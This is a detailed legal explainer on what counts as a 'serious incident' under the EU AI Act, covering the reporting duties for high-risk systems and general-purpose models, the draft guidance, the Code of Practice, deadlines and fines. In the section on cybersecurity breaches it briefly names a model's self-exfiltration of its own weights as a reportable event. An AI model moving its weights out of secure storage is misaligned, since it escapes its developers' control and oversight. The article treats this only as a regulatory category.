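# What counts as a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act, for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models

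## One definition and two reporting duties

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions start to apply in stages. The Act regulates AI systems according to the risk that their use carries. A separate chapter covers the large models on which many of those systems run. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service, shows that Parliament and Council added this chapter during the negotiations. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to anyone who places a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

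The Act requires certain companies to tell the authorities when their AI has contributed to serious harm, an event it calls a "serious incident". The aim, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) notice on its draft guidance for Article 73, is to detect risks early and allow quick action. The Act defines the term once, in Article 3(49), and uses it in two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, and Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Nearly every word in those two phrases has a specific legal meaning.

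### Systems, models and the companies responsible

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. The European Parliament's timeline lists OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples. An AI system is what people use, a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, decisions or other outputs. A GPT model becomes part of a system such as ChatGPT only when OpenAI adds further components, such as the window in which a user types.

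The Act classes a system as high-risk because of its use. The system must either be a product that EU safety law already regulates, or a safety component of one, or serve a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of the first route, and CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples of the second. The same model can therefore be used in a high-risk CV sorter and in a tool for writing wedding speeches that isn't high-risk.

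The systemic-risk class is based on a model's capability rather than any one use, and covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to meet this standard if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The flagship models of OpenAI and Google are the obvious examples of the class.

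Suppose a software firm in Lyon builds a CV sorter on one of OpenAI's models and sells it to a supermarket chain. OpenAI is the provider of the model because it developed the model and markets it under its own name. The Lyon firm is the provider of the system, and also a downstream provider because it built the system on a model. The supermarket chain is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority in the course of business. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes at home is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. One company can hold several of these roles at once. For example, OpenAI is the provider of its GPT models and also of ChatGPT.

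### The wording of Article 3(49)

Under Article 3(49), an event is a serious incident if an AI system malfunctions or has an incident, and this "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four harms.

The event must be an incident or a malfunctioning, and the Act defines neither word. A CV sorter that silently discards every application submitted as a scanned image would be malfunctioning. "Incident" presumably adds something, and the natural reading is that it includes harm from a system that worked as its provider intended. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism of the definition's vague and undefined terms, on which companies have to base their reporting procedures.

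The definition of a serious incident covers any AI system, but Article 73 requires reports only for high-risk ones. An ordinary chatbot can therefore have an incident that meets the legal definition but that no one has to report under Article 73. The definition fits Article 55 awkwardly because that article applies to models, and a model is not a system.

The link between the AI system and the harm may be direct or indirect. A surgical robot that cuts an artery harms the patient directly. If a bank clerk refuses a loan because of a credit-scoring system's faulty score, the refusal is an indirect result of that score. Article 3(49) does not limit the number of steps between the system and the harm, but it requires that the harm occur. The Commission's 2021 proposal also covered events that "might have led" to harm, but the legislators dropped those words from the final text, so a near miss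 falls outside the definition.

Any one of the four harms is enough. Article 55 of the EU AI Act (2024), *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, adds no harms of its own, so the same list serves for models:

- (a) "The death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health." A single victim suffices.
- (b) "A serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure." Both adjectives have to be true. Read literally, a blackout that lasts two days and ends with full restoration of the grid is serious and still does not qualify.
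- (c) "The infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights." Here the harm is a breach of law. If the Lyon firm's CV sorter marks women down, the breach of EU equal-treatment law is itself the harm, and nobody has to show an injury or a loss.
- (d) "Serious harm to property or the environment." The definition gives no figure in euros or hectares.

The definition requires harms (a), (b) and (d) to be "serious", except for death. It doesn't require this of (c), so on the bare text a small infringement of a fundamental-rights obligation counts as much as a large one. Small infringements, such as wrongly turning away one applicant, are likely to be far more common than deaths or blackouts. Harm (c) is also the only one that requires a provider to answer a legal question before recognising it.

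### The two duties side by side

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* is a long provision with eleven paragraphs. Article 55(1)(c) is half a sentence.

| | Article 73 | Article 55(1)(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk |
| Who receives the report | The market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred; for some systems, the AI Office | The AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities |
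| What triggers it | The provider establishes a causal link between system and incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one | No trigger in the article itself beyond the existence of a serious incident |
| Timing | Immediately after that, and at most 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident; less for the gravest cases | "Without undue delay" |

A market surveillance authority is the national body that polices products on its country's market. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

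Recital 115, part of the Act's preamble, gives some non-binding guidance on what triggers the duty to report. It refers to cases where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". This is wider than Article 73 in one respect, because it includes harm done during a model's development, while Article 73 concerns systems already on the market. It seems narrower in another, because "causes" implies a stronger link than the definition's "directly or indirectly leads to". The definition's wording should prevail because it is in the operative text, although a provider that didn't want to report could cite the recital.

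The duties also differ in what a provider has to do besides reporting. Article 55(1)(c) requires the model provider to "keep track of" and document relevant information about serious incidents, and the report must cover possible corrective measures. The Act lets such providers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 supplies most of the detail. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate after reporting, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before it informs the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could interfere with a later inquiry into the causes. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, so in principle the Commission learns of incidents involving both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

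One event can trigger both duties. If the CV sorter from Lyon discriminates because of a flaw in the underlying model, the Lyon firm would have to report to the authority in each country where the incident occurred, and OpenAI might have to report to the AI Office. The reporting route changes if OpenAI builds and sells the CV sorter itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and is better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the model. The same goes for systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. Providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises report to it under a new Article 75(1a), with the Article 73 deadlines, and the AI Office passes the information to the authority of the country where the provider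 or its legal representative is based. Some systems, including regulated products and critical infrastructure, stay with national authorities.

### Fines

The Commission can fine model providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a developer with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €300 million.

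Article 99(4) sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of listed provisions, but Article 73 is not on the list. A missed report under Article 73 instead falls under Article 99(1), which tells member states to lay down "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for any infringement of the Act, so the amount may differ from country to country. Article 99(4) could still apply indirectly, because its list includes the general obligations of high-risk providers in Article 16. One of these is to run a quality management system with a procedure for reporting serious incidents. A provider with no such procedure plainly risks a fine under Article 99(4), while one that has a procedure but fails to follow it has a better argument against that fine.

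The European Union's amending law closed this gap for the systems that the AI Office supervises. Under the new Article 75c(4), infringing any applicable provision of the Act can lead to the Article 99(4) fine, even if Article 99(4) doesn't list that provision. If OpenAI sold a CV sorter and failed to report a serious incident, its maximum fine would be clear from the Act itself, but finding the maximum for the firm in Lyon would require checking French law.

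### What applies on 6 December 2026

The model duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to investigate and fine providers began only on 2 August 2026. In the year between, according to the Commission, the AI Office received information from providers and held technical dialogues with them about how they handle systemic risks. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

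Most of the rules for high-risk systems were also due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the technical standards that providers need were late, as were many of the national authorities, and the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

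The text of the European Union's amending law does not postpone Article 73. The law moves the date for Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, but the EU AI Act's table of contents lists Article 73 much later, in a section on sharing information about serious incidents. Article 73 therefore follows the general date of 2 August 2026 and is in force.

Article 73, however, binds almost nobody yet. Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III and so is among the postponed rules. Until it applies, no system is legally high-risk, so there are no "providers of high-risk AI systems" for the duty to cover. This is an inference from the structure of the Act. It can be disputed, since CV sorters are already on the Annex III list and the legislators could have postponed Article 73 too, but two deadlines in the amending law would make little sense if providers already had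 to report. The law gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on post-market monitoring, the routine by which providers of high-risk systems watch their products in use. It also removes machinery from the direct scope of Article 73 and requires the Commission to add equivalent duties to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, to match the start of the high-risk rules.

The transitional rule in Article 111(2) resolves most of the remaining doubt. If a high-risk system reaches the market before the postponed rules apply, the Act binds the companies concerned only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. The date the first unit is sold counts for every later unit of the same type and model. The firm in Lyon could launch its CV sorter in November 2027, keep selling it unchanged for years, and never have to file a report under Article 73. Only systems intended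 for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

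## How the definition is read for high-risk systems

Providers of high-risk systems have time to prepare for Article 73, but the only official guidance is a draft. Article 73(7) required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* came out on 26 September 2025. The draft is not binding, and some of its examples are still blank.

### Incidents and malfunctions

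The European Commission describes a malfunction as a system's failure to perform as intended or to meet the performance stated in its technical documentation. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. Providers need not distinguish strictly between the two, and the same examples apply to both: misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour.

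Taken literally, these descriptions exclude a system that works exactly as its provider designed it. Yet the draft later gives two examples of such systems. One decides whose electricity to cut when supply runs short and uses a proxy for household income, so poor areas lose power first. The other is a lending model that takes postcode as an input and turns down applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods. These examples fit the descriptions only if "as intended" includes an intention to obey the law. That reading is better because otherwise a provider that built discrimination into its product would have less to report than one whose product failed.

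A misclassification has to be reported only if it leads to one of the four harms. The definition therefore does not require a report every time a model "hiccups", which Hadrien Valembois warned against in BSA's *EU* (2025), a statement from the Business Software Alliance, which represents enterprise software companies. Valembois argued that such a requirement would make the reporting system noisy, costly and less able to spot serious incidents. The number of reports depends on how far the causal link extends and how severe the harm must be.

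### Indirect causation

The Commission proposes what DLA Piper calls a "but for" test: an incident causes a harm if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without it. Secondary effects count. The draft gives four examples of indirect causation, and in each of them someone acts on a wrong output:

- A physician makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision after a system misreads a medical image.
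- A doctor misses an easily identified condition because a system classed the patient as low-risk.
- A lender refuses a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly flagged the applicant as unreliable.
- An employer considers only the applications that a CV sorter let through, after the sorter discarded highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity.

A professional's decision therefore does not break the causal chain. If the physician would have ordered a biopsy had the software marked the tumour, the software's error caused the harm. The European Commission's draft excludes incidents that result from users' "unexpected errors", which gives the provider some support for arguing that a careful physician would have noticed the tumour anyway. But the provider can hardly call the physician's reliance on the software unexpected, because Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight,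 specifically mentions people's tendency to rely too much on automated output. The provider would have a better defence if the physician had opened the wrong patient's file.

The draft also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that a provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour. Suppose the Lyon firm's instructions require recruiters to read every application, but the supermarket chain's recruiters read only the fifty that the CV sorter ranks highest. This misuse is easy to predict, so any resulting harm counts. If the chain ran its employees' old CVs through the tool to decide whom to dismiss, the firm could more plausibly argue that nobody would have expected that use.

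Article 3(49) does not mention misuse, so the Commission added this limit itself. It restricts the kind of use but not the length of the causal chain. For example, if a shopkeeper loses her business after a wrongful loan refusal and then falls seriously ill, each step might pass the but-for test.

Under Article 73(2), a provider must report once there is a "reasonable likelihood" of the link, even without proof. The Act places the full investigation after the report, so this standard cannot depend on the investigation's results. It still seems to call for some quick checks, such as obtaining the logs, running the same input again and asking the deployer what its staff did with the output. The draft makes the standard less clear by also using the phrase "more probable". In its *Consultation Response* (2025), the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks and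 other financial firms, said that combining likely and indirect causes is confusing without quantitative criteria.

A reasonable likelihood of causation is a lower standard than "more probable than not", and the difference matters when a system raises a risk that already existed. Suppose software that ranks emergency calls makes an error, and the delay raises the patients' risk of dying from 10% to 15%. Of every 15 deaths, 10 would have happened anyway, so the chance that the delay caused any particular death is one in three. A provider that reported only when causation was more probable than not would report none of these deaths. But one in three is surely a reasonable likelihood, and for deaths Article 73(4) sets an even lower threshold, requiring the provider to report as soon as it "suspects" a causal relationship.

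A narrow reading of causation would deprive authorities of most of the information they need. High-risk systems must have human oversight, so a person often comes between the system's output and any harm. A duty confined to direct causes would cover surgical robots but miss much of what goes wrong in recruitment and lending. A broad reading takes providers time and exposes them to legal risk, since a report may help someone who later sues. It also burdens the authorities, which must take appropriate measures within seven days of each notification. These burdens are easier to limit, because a severity threshold can still filter out trivial cases.

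### Thresholds for health, infrastructure, property and the environment

The European Commission adapts its list of serious harms to health from its medical-device guidance. The list includes life-threatening injury, a new or prolonged hospital stay, chronic disease, psychological illness that impairs daily functioning, and harm to a foetus. It also includes temporary impairment of a body function, which could cover a sprained wrist. According to a footnote, the assessment of seriousness should generally consider scale, scope and monetary value, so a provider could probably leave a sprained wrist unreported.

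A disruption of critical infrastructure is serious if, for example, it might put lives in imminent danger, destroys key infrastructure or disrupts social and economic activity. Almost any large blackout would meet this condition, so whether one counts as a serious incident depends mostly on the second condition, that the disruption is irreversible. The Commission interprets "irreversible" less strictly than the word suggests. A disruption can be irreversible if it requires the rebuilding of physical infrastructure, destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available, contaminates water, or corrupts essential records beyond recovery. The two-day blackout still doesn't qualify, but if it also destroyed transformers that are hard to replace, it could, even though power was restored.

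*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) criticizes the definition for excluding many harms that are serious by common-sense standards. An ordinary blackout is one example. The paper also notes that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish the reports made under the two reporting duties.

Under the draft, damage to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price, and it is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. Because the threshold is a percentage, €2 million of fire damage to a warehouse bought for €50 million falls below it, at 4%, while the destruction of a €300 bicycle exceeds it. The European Commission lists other factors that might correct such odd results, including cultural significance, effects on people's livelihoods and whether the owner can restore the property. For environmental damage, it relies on existing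 EU directives, which consider the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage and the condition of the area beforehand.

### The threshold for fundamental rights

Harm (c) is the most disputed because the Act sets no threshold for it. *It's complicated* (2025), a study of the Act and non-discrimination law, points out that this is the part of the definition that links serious incidents to discrimination. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) treats harm (c) as a partial exception to the rule that harm must already have occurred, presumably because a company can break the law before anyone feels the effects.

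The European Commission wants reports only of infringements that interfere significantly and on a large scale with rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It gives three examples: a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit scorer that excludes people with names from a certain region, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. The Commission reasons that Article 73 covers only "serious" incidents, and that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. It could also cite the OECD, whose framework it tries to follow and whose definition of a serious AI incident requires a "serious" violation of human rights or a "serious" breach of the law that protects them.

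The Act's wording is a strong argument on the other side. Legislators put "serious" into the other three harms, so they presumably left it out of this one on purpose. They could easily have included it, as the OECD's very similar list does. "Serious incident" is also a defined term, so an event that meets the definition should not have to pass a further test of seriousness. "Large scale" has even less support in the text, because the Act handles scale separately, by setting a shorter deadline for widespread infringements.

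The guidance cannot override the Act's text. Article 73(7) lets the Commission help providers comply, but not amend the definition, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the definition means. A provider that followed the guidance in good faith would have a good argument against a heavy fine, but a court could still find that it should have reported. The court might accept "significantly", since the defined term contains the word "serious", but it would have more trouble finding a basis in the text for "on a large scale".

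Suppose the Lyon firm's CV sorter rejects one woman because of her sex. Equal-treatment law protects each applicant, so this is a serious incident under the Act's wording alone. Under the draft, it is one only if others have been treated the same way. They probably have been, because software tends to apply the same rule to everyone. The two readings are most likely to give different results for isolated errors, such as a wrong setting for a single vacancy, and for tools that few people use.

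A recruitment tool that systematically marks women down is clearly reportable under either reading, provided enough people apply. But the Commission does not say how many applicants are enough. A supermarket chain with 20,000 applicants a year would presumably count as large-scale, while a dental practice with twelve might not. The draft also does not specify whether to count one deployer's applicants or those of all the provider's customers. Counting all of them makes more sense, because the provider has the duty to report and the fault is in its product.

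AFME asked for objective criteria and noted that the draft elsewhere seems to include single incidents. The refused-loan example supports this criticism. One person is wrongly denied credit, which is not an injury, a blackout or damage to property, so it could only be harm (c), a breach of a fundamental-rights obligation. But one refusal is not large-scale, and a wrong score does not necessarily breach such an obligation. The Commission uses the case to illustrate causation, but a reader could easily mistake it for an example of a reportable incident.

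AFME also described a case in which the supplier of the general-purpose model underlying the recruitment tool updates the model and introduces a new bias. The tool then starts to reject members of one group, although its own provider has changed nothing. The tool's provider would have to recognise the pattern and its legal significance before it could report.

### The reporting procedure

Besides requiring an immediate report, the EU AI Act sets outer limits that depend on the event and run from the day of awareness:

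| Event | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

For the 15-day limit, which applies "in any event", a provider would have a weak argument that it is not "aware" of a serious incident until it knows that its system caused the harm. If the facts are incomplete, the provider may send an initial report and complete it later. The Commission recommends this when nobody can yet tell whether damage to infrastructure is irreversible.

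Article 3(61) defines a widespread infringement as a breach of EU law protecting individuals' interests that takes one of two forms. In the first, the breach harms or is likely to harm the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where it originated, or where the provider or the responsible deployer is based. In the second, the same operator commits breaches with common features in at least three member states at the same time. The European Commission adds that the event must also be a serious incident, although Article 73(3) lists widespread infringements and serious incidents as alternatives. Without the Commission's condition, providers would have to report some harms that were likely but had not occurred.

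If the CV sorter from Lyon marks women down in France, Belgium and Spain at once, the firm may have two days to report instead of fifteen. Breaches big enough to pass the draft's large-scale test will often cross borders, so the shortest deadline is more likely to apply to some of the hardest legal questions.

The European Commission interprets the ban on altering the system before informing the authorities as covering any change that could interfere with their assessment, such as software updates, overwritten training data and modified logs. AFME objected that updates and configuration changes are a normal part of fixing a fault, and proposed restricting only those that "may significantly affect" an investigation. A provider can largely avoid the problem by notifying the authority before installing the fix and keeping a copy of the old version.

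Deployers have a separate duty under Article 26(5). If the supermarket chain identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the Lyon firm first, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within that time, the deployer takes over its obligations. AFME asked why deployers should get one day when providers get up to fifteen, and suggested that a provider's report should make the deployer's unnecessary. The difference is partly justified because a deployer only has to pass on what it has seen, while the provider has to look for a cause. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, instead proposes that the provider and the authority receive the report at the same time. This would prevent a slow or uncooperative provider from delaying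 the authority's involvement.

### Overlap with other reporting laws

Two exceptions limit the reporting duty to harm (c). One of them, Article 73(10), covers AI in medical devices. Diagnostic software is usually a medical device, so a provider would normally report the misread scan under medical-device law and not under Article 73, even though the scan is the Commission's first example of indirect causation.

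Article 73(9) makes an exception for the uses listed in Annex III when the provider is already subject to equivalent reporting duties under another EU law. The European Commission applies this exception to critical infrastructure, because two directives already require operators to report disruptions. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive sets a limit of 24 hours. The cybersecurity directive NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

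This reading would remove most infrastructure failures from Article 73, although the draft includes a page on when to report them. It also goes further than the Act, where the exception depends on whether the *provider* is subject to the other law. A grid operator that builds its own software is subject to that law, but a software company that sells to the grid operator may not be, in which case the exception should not apply to it.

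The same problem arises in finance, where the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report major technology incidents. AFME wanted the guidance to refer to systems that financial firms deploy, which would extend the exception to products banks buy from outside suppliers. It also asked for a "report once" rule that would cover fundamental rights, arguing that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires such reports. But the GDPR's notification duty concerns personal data breaches, such as leaks and losses, so a bank that discriminates using accurate, securely held data would have no breach to report.

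The maker of an AI-equipped lift or toy may have to report the same event under both the Act and product law. The Commission has promised to explain later how these duties fit together. Article 73 does not apply to AI in cars and aircraft, because separate legislation covers those products.

### The template and the consultation

The Commission published a draft reporting form with the guidance. The form's five parts cover administrative details, the AI system, the incident, the provider's analysis and any further comments. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, expects the form to give authorities across the EU consistent and comparable data. AFME asked for more fields, including the categories of personal data involved, whether the decision was automated, and the reference numbers of reports under other laws. It also wanted a secure way to attach logs and model versions.

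The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* ran for six weeks and closed on 7 November 2025. One of its 38 questions asked for examples of infringements that do *not* interfere significantly with Charter rights on a large scale, so the Commission evidently had not decided where to set the lower limit for reportable infringements. BSA wanted reports only where companies "seriously infringe fundamental rights", which would add the word "seriously", which the legislators left out.

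Civil society also took part in the consultation, but respondents had only 500 characters to explain most disagreements with the Commission's examples, which left little room for legal argument. Because of this limit, Pandit (2025) published a longer version of the AI Accountability Lab's answers in *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance*.

The AI Office promised a summary of the responses. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it by 6 December 2026.

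## How the definition is read for general-purpose models

The Commission's draft guidance explains the definition only for high-risk systems. Latham & Watkins notes that it does not address Article 55(1)(c), the reporting duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk, but advises companies with both duties to align their reporting where possible. Providers of these models therefore have to work from the Act, the Code of Practice and a reporting template. Their first difficulty is that the definition refers to the failure of an AI system, not a model.

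### The mismatch between system and model

The difficulty follows from three premises:

1. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report "serious incidents" but does not explain the term.
2. Under Article 3(49), an event counts only if it is an incident of *an AI system* or a malfunction in one, and the definitions in Article 3 apply throughout the Act.
3. A general-purpose model is not an AI system. The definition of "provider" in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act lists the two as alternatives, and recital 97 states that a model on its own does not constitute a system.

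A fault in a model is therefore not a serious incident in itself. On a literal reading, the model's provider has nothing to report until a system built on the model has an incident or malfunctions.

This reading excludes less than it seems to. A model does nothing until someone runs it, and a model running on a server that takes in and returns text probably meets the Act's broad definition of an AI system. The system does not have to be high-risk, either. Suppose a chatbot advises a user to mix two cleaning products and the fumes kill her. Article 73 does not cover ordinary chatbots, but if this one uses a model with systemic risk, the model's provider has to report the death under Article 55.

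The literal reading does exclude problems that involve no working system, and theft is the clearest case. If someone copies a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model), no system has malfunctioned. The thieves may later build a system on the weights and do harm with it, but the theft itself is not an incident of an AI system.

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act does not specify whose serious incidents a provider must report, so a strictly literal reading would make OpenAI report accidents involving Google's models. Even a literal reader therefore needs recital 115, which concerns incidents that "the development or use of the model causes", to limit the duty to incidents linked to the provider's own models.

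The purposive reading relies more heavily on the recital. It treats harm that results from a model's development or use as a serious incident, even if no one can identify a system that failed. EU courts regularly consider a provision's context and purpose as well as its wording. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies the same methods, and the principle that a rule should have practical effect, to another part of the Code. The Act's history also supports this reading. The Commission wrote the definition for its 2021 proposal, which had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the legislators reused the term when they added one, so the word "system" looks more like a leftover from the proposal than a decision to exempt models.

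There are two good replies. The first is that the Court of Justice has held that a recital cannot justify departing from the wording of an article. The second is that recital 115 uses the defined term "serious incident", so it may only describe a flaw in the model that makes a system fail, which then causes harm. A company facing a fine would also argue, with a fair chance of success, that a penalty needs a clear legal basis, but a provider deciding whether to report has more to lose by relying on that argument. The two readings give the same result in most cases, because a model usually causes harm through a running system.

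### Actual harm and foreseeable harm

The definition also fits models badly because it requires harm to have occurred. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by reference to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", and recital 110 gives major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health and safety as examples. Suppose a model helps someone plan a chemical attack and the police arrest him before he makes anything. Legislators created the systemic-risk class because of dangers like this, but no serious incident has occurred, so Article 55(1)(c) would require a report only after an attack.

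Other definitions avoid this result. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. The OECD has a separate term, "serious AI hazard", for an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident.

The Act deals with foreseeable harm in Article 55(1)(a) and (b), which require providers to test their models and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. That leaves point (c) for harm that has occurred. This division makes the Act consistent, but point (c) does not require providers to report near misses, which are often the best evidence that a risk assessment was wrong.

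In another respect, the definition is too wide for systemic risk. A single death is enough for an incident to be serious, while recital 110 is about large-scale events. The chatbot's advice on cleaning products would be reportable even though it poses little systemic risk.

### How signatories of the Code report

Commitment 9 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out a procedure for reporting serious incidents. Formally, the Code keeps the Act's definition, because its glossary gives the definitions in Article 3 priority over any competing interpretation. But the deadlines in Measure 9.3 depend on whether the involvement of the signatory's *model* directly or indirectly led to a harm, which a signatory can determine without first identifying a system that failed. The chapter's recitals, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also call for "purposive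 interpretation" of the Code, but this doesn't settle how a court will read the Act.

A model provider often cannot see the harm directly, because it may occur in a customer's product. Measure 9.1 therefore requires signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also consider the monitoring methods in Measure 3.5. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) lists watching software repositories, known malware and public forums among these methods. Signatories must also make it easier for downstream providers, users and others to report incidents by telling them about any direct reporting channels.

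The initial report has seven parts:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm and the victims
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the available evidence of the model's involvement
- what the provider has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

A root cause analysis and any related pattern that the provider has found while monitoring the model can follow later. The analysis covers the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed. Signatories report to the best of their knowledge and note what they do not yet know.

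The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report, at the latest |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health | 15 days |
| Infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |
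| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

Apart from the second row, these limits match those in Article 73, but they run from a different point, the day the signatory becomes aware that its model was *involved*. If OpenAI read about a death in a newspaper in March but learned only in May that the product concerned ran on its model, the ten days would start in May. A provider can know that its model was involved long before it knows whether the model was at fault, but it cannot wait for the root cause analysis, because a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report.

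While an incident remains unresolved, the signatory must send an updated report at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. If a signatory learns on 1 March that its model was involved in a death, its initial report is due by 11 March. If it files that day, updates are due by 8 April and 6 May. If it then resolves the incident on 20 May, the final report is due by 19 July. An incident is resolved when the signatory has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks, so the resolution date depends largely on the signatory's own work. The signatory must keep the documentation for at least five years.

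Hennis notes that the Act never mentions near misses, while the Code treats them as possible grounds for reassessing a provider's safety framework and updating the report on a model's risks. They can also appear among the patterns in a serious incident report. But a near miss alone does not start any of the deadlines in Measure 9.3, so the AI Office may hear of it late or not at all.

### Cybersecurity breaches

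The five-day category has no counterpart in Article 3(49). It includes cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", meaning that an intruder, or the model itself, gets access to the weights or moves them out of secure storage. Some breaches also cause one of the four harms. An attack that shuts down a hospital can kill patients, and one that exposes medical records may involve a breach of data-protection law. But the theft of weights does not by itself injure anyone or disrupt infrastructure. A provider could call it serious harm to property because the weights are valuable, although the owner can still use them after they are copied.

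The more natural reading of the Code is that signatories have promised to report serious breaches whether or not they cause one of the four harms. Another reading reconciles the Code with the Act by applying the five-day limit only to breaches that also cause one of those harms. But this would leave out most thefts of weights, which the Code specifically mentions, and the breach category would do little more than shorten some 15-day deadlines.

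That promise goes beyond the duty in the Act. Recital 115 deals with model theft and accidental leaks in a separate sentence, as dangers that good cybersecurity should prevent. Article 55(1) likewise separates incident reports, in point (c), from cybersecurity, in point (d). A signatory that hides a theft breaks its commitment under the Code, but it probably does not infringe Article 55(1)(c) if none of the four harms follows. It may still infringe point (d) if its security was inadequate.

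### Providers that have not signed

Recital 41 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not give a presumption of conformity. The Commission may therefore still find that a signatory has broken the Act. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, notes that the Code is voluntary but also describes its commitments as "binding obligations", which is too strong.

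A company that does not sign the Code is still bound by Article 55(1)(c). Meta, for example, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that such a provider may use other appropriate methods to comply, and Article 55(2) requires it to demonstrate them to the Commission. It has no fixed deadlines, such as the five-day rule for breaches, and does not have to send updates every four weeks. It must report "without undue delay", and the AI Office will probably use the Code's deadlines to judge what that means. A non-signatory that took 12 days to report a death would not have missed a legal deadline, but it would need a good explanation.

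The AI Office can ask for that explanation whether or not a provider has signed the code of practice. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026. Signing can still affect the size of a fine, because under Article 101 the Commission must take commitments made under a code of practice into account when it sets the amount.

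### The template for models

The Commission published its reporting template for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission said the form would make reporting consistent and transparent and help providers follow the Code, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). In the template, act legal found no field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, though it had expected one. This omission is awkward because one incident can produce several reports.

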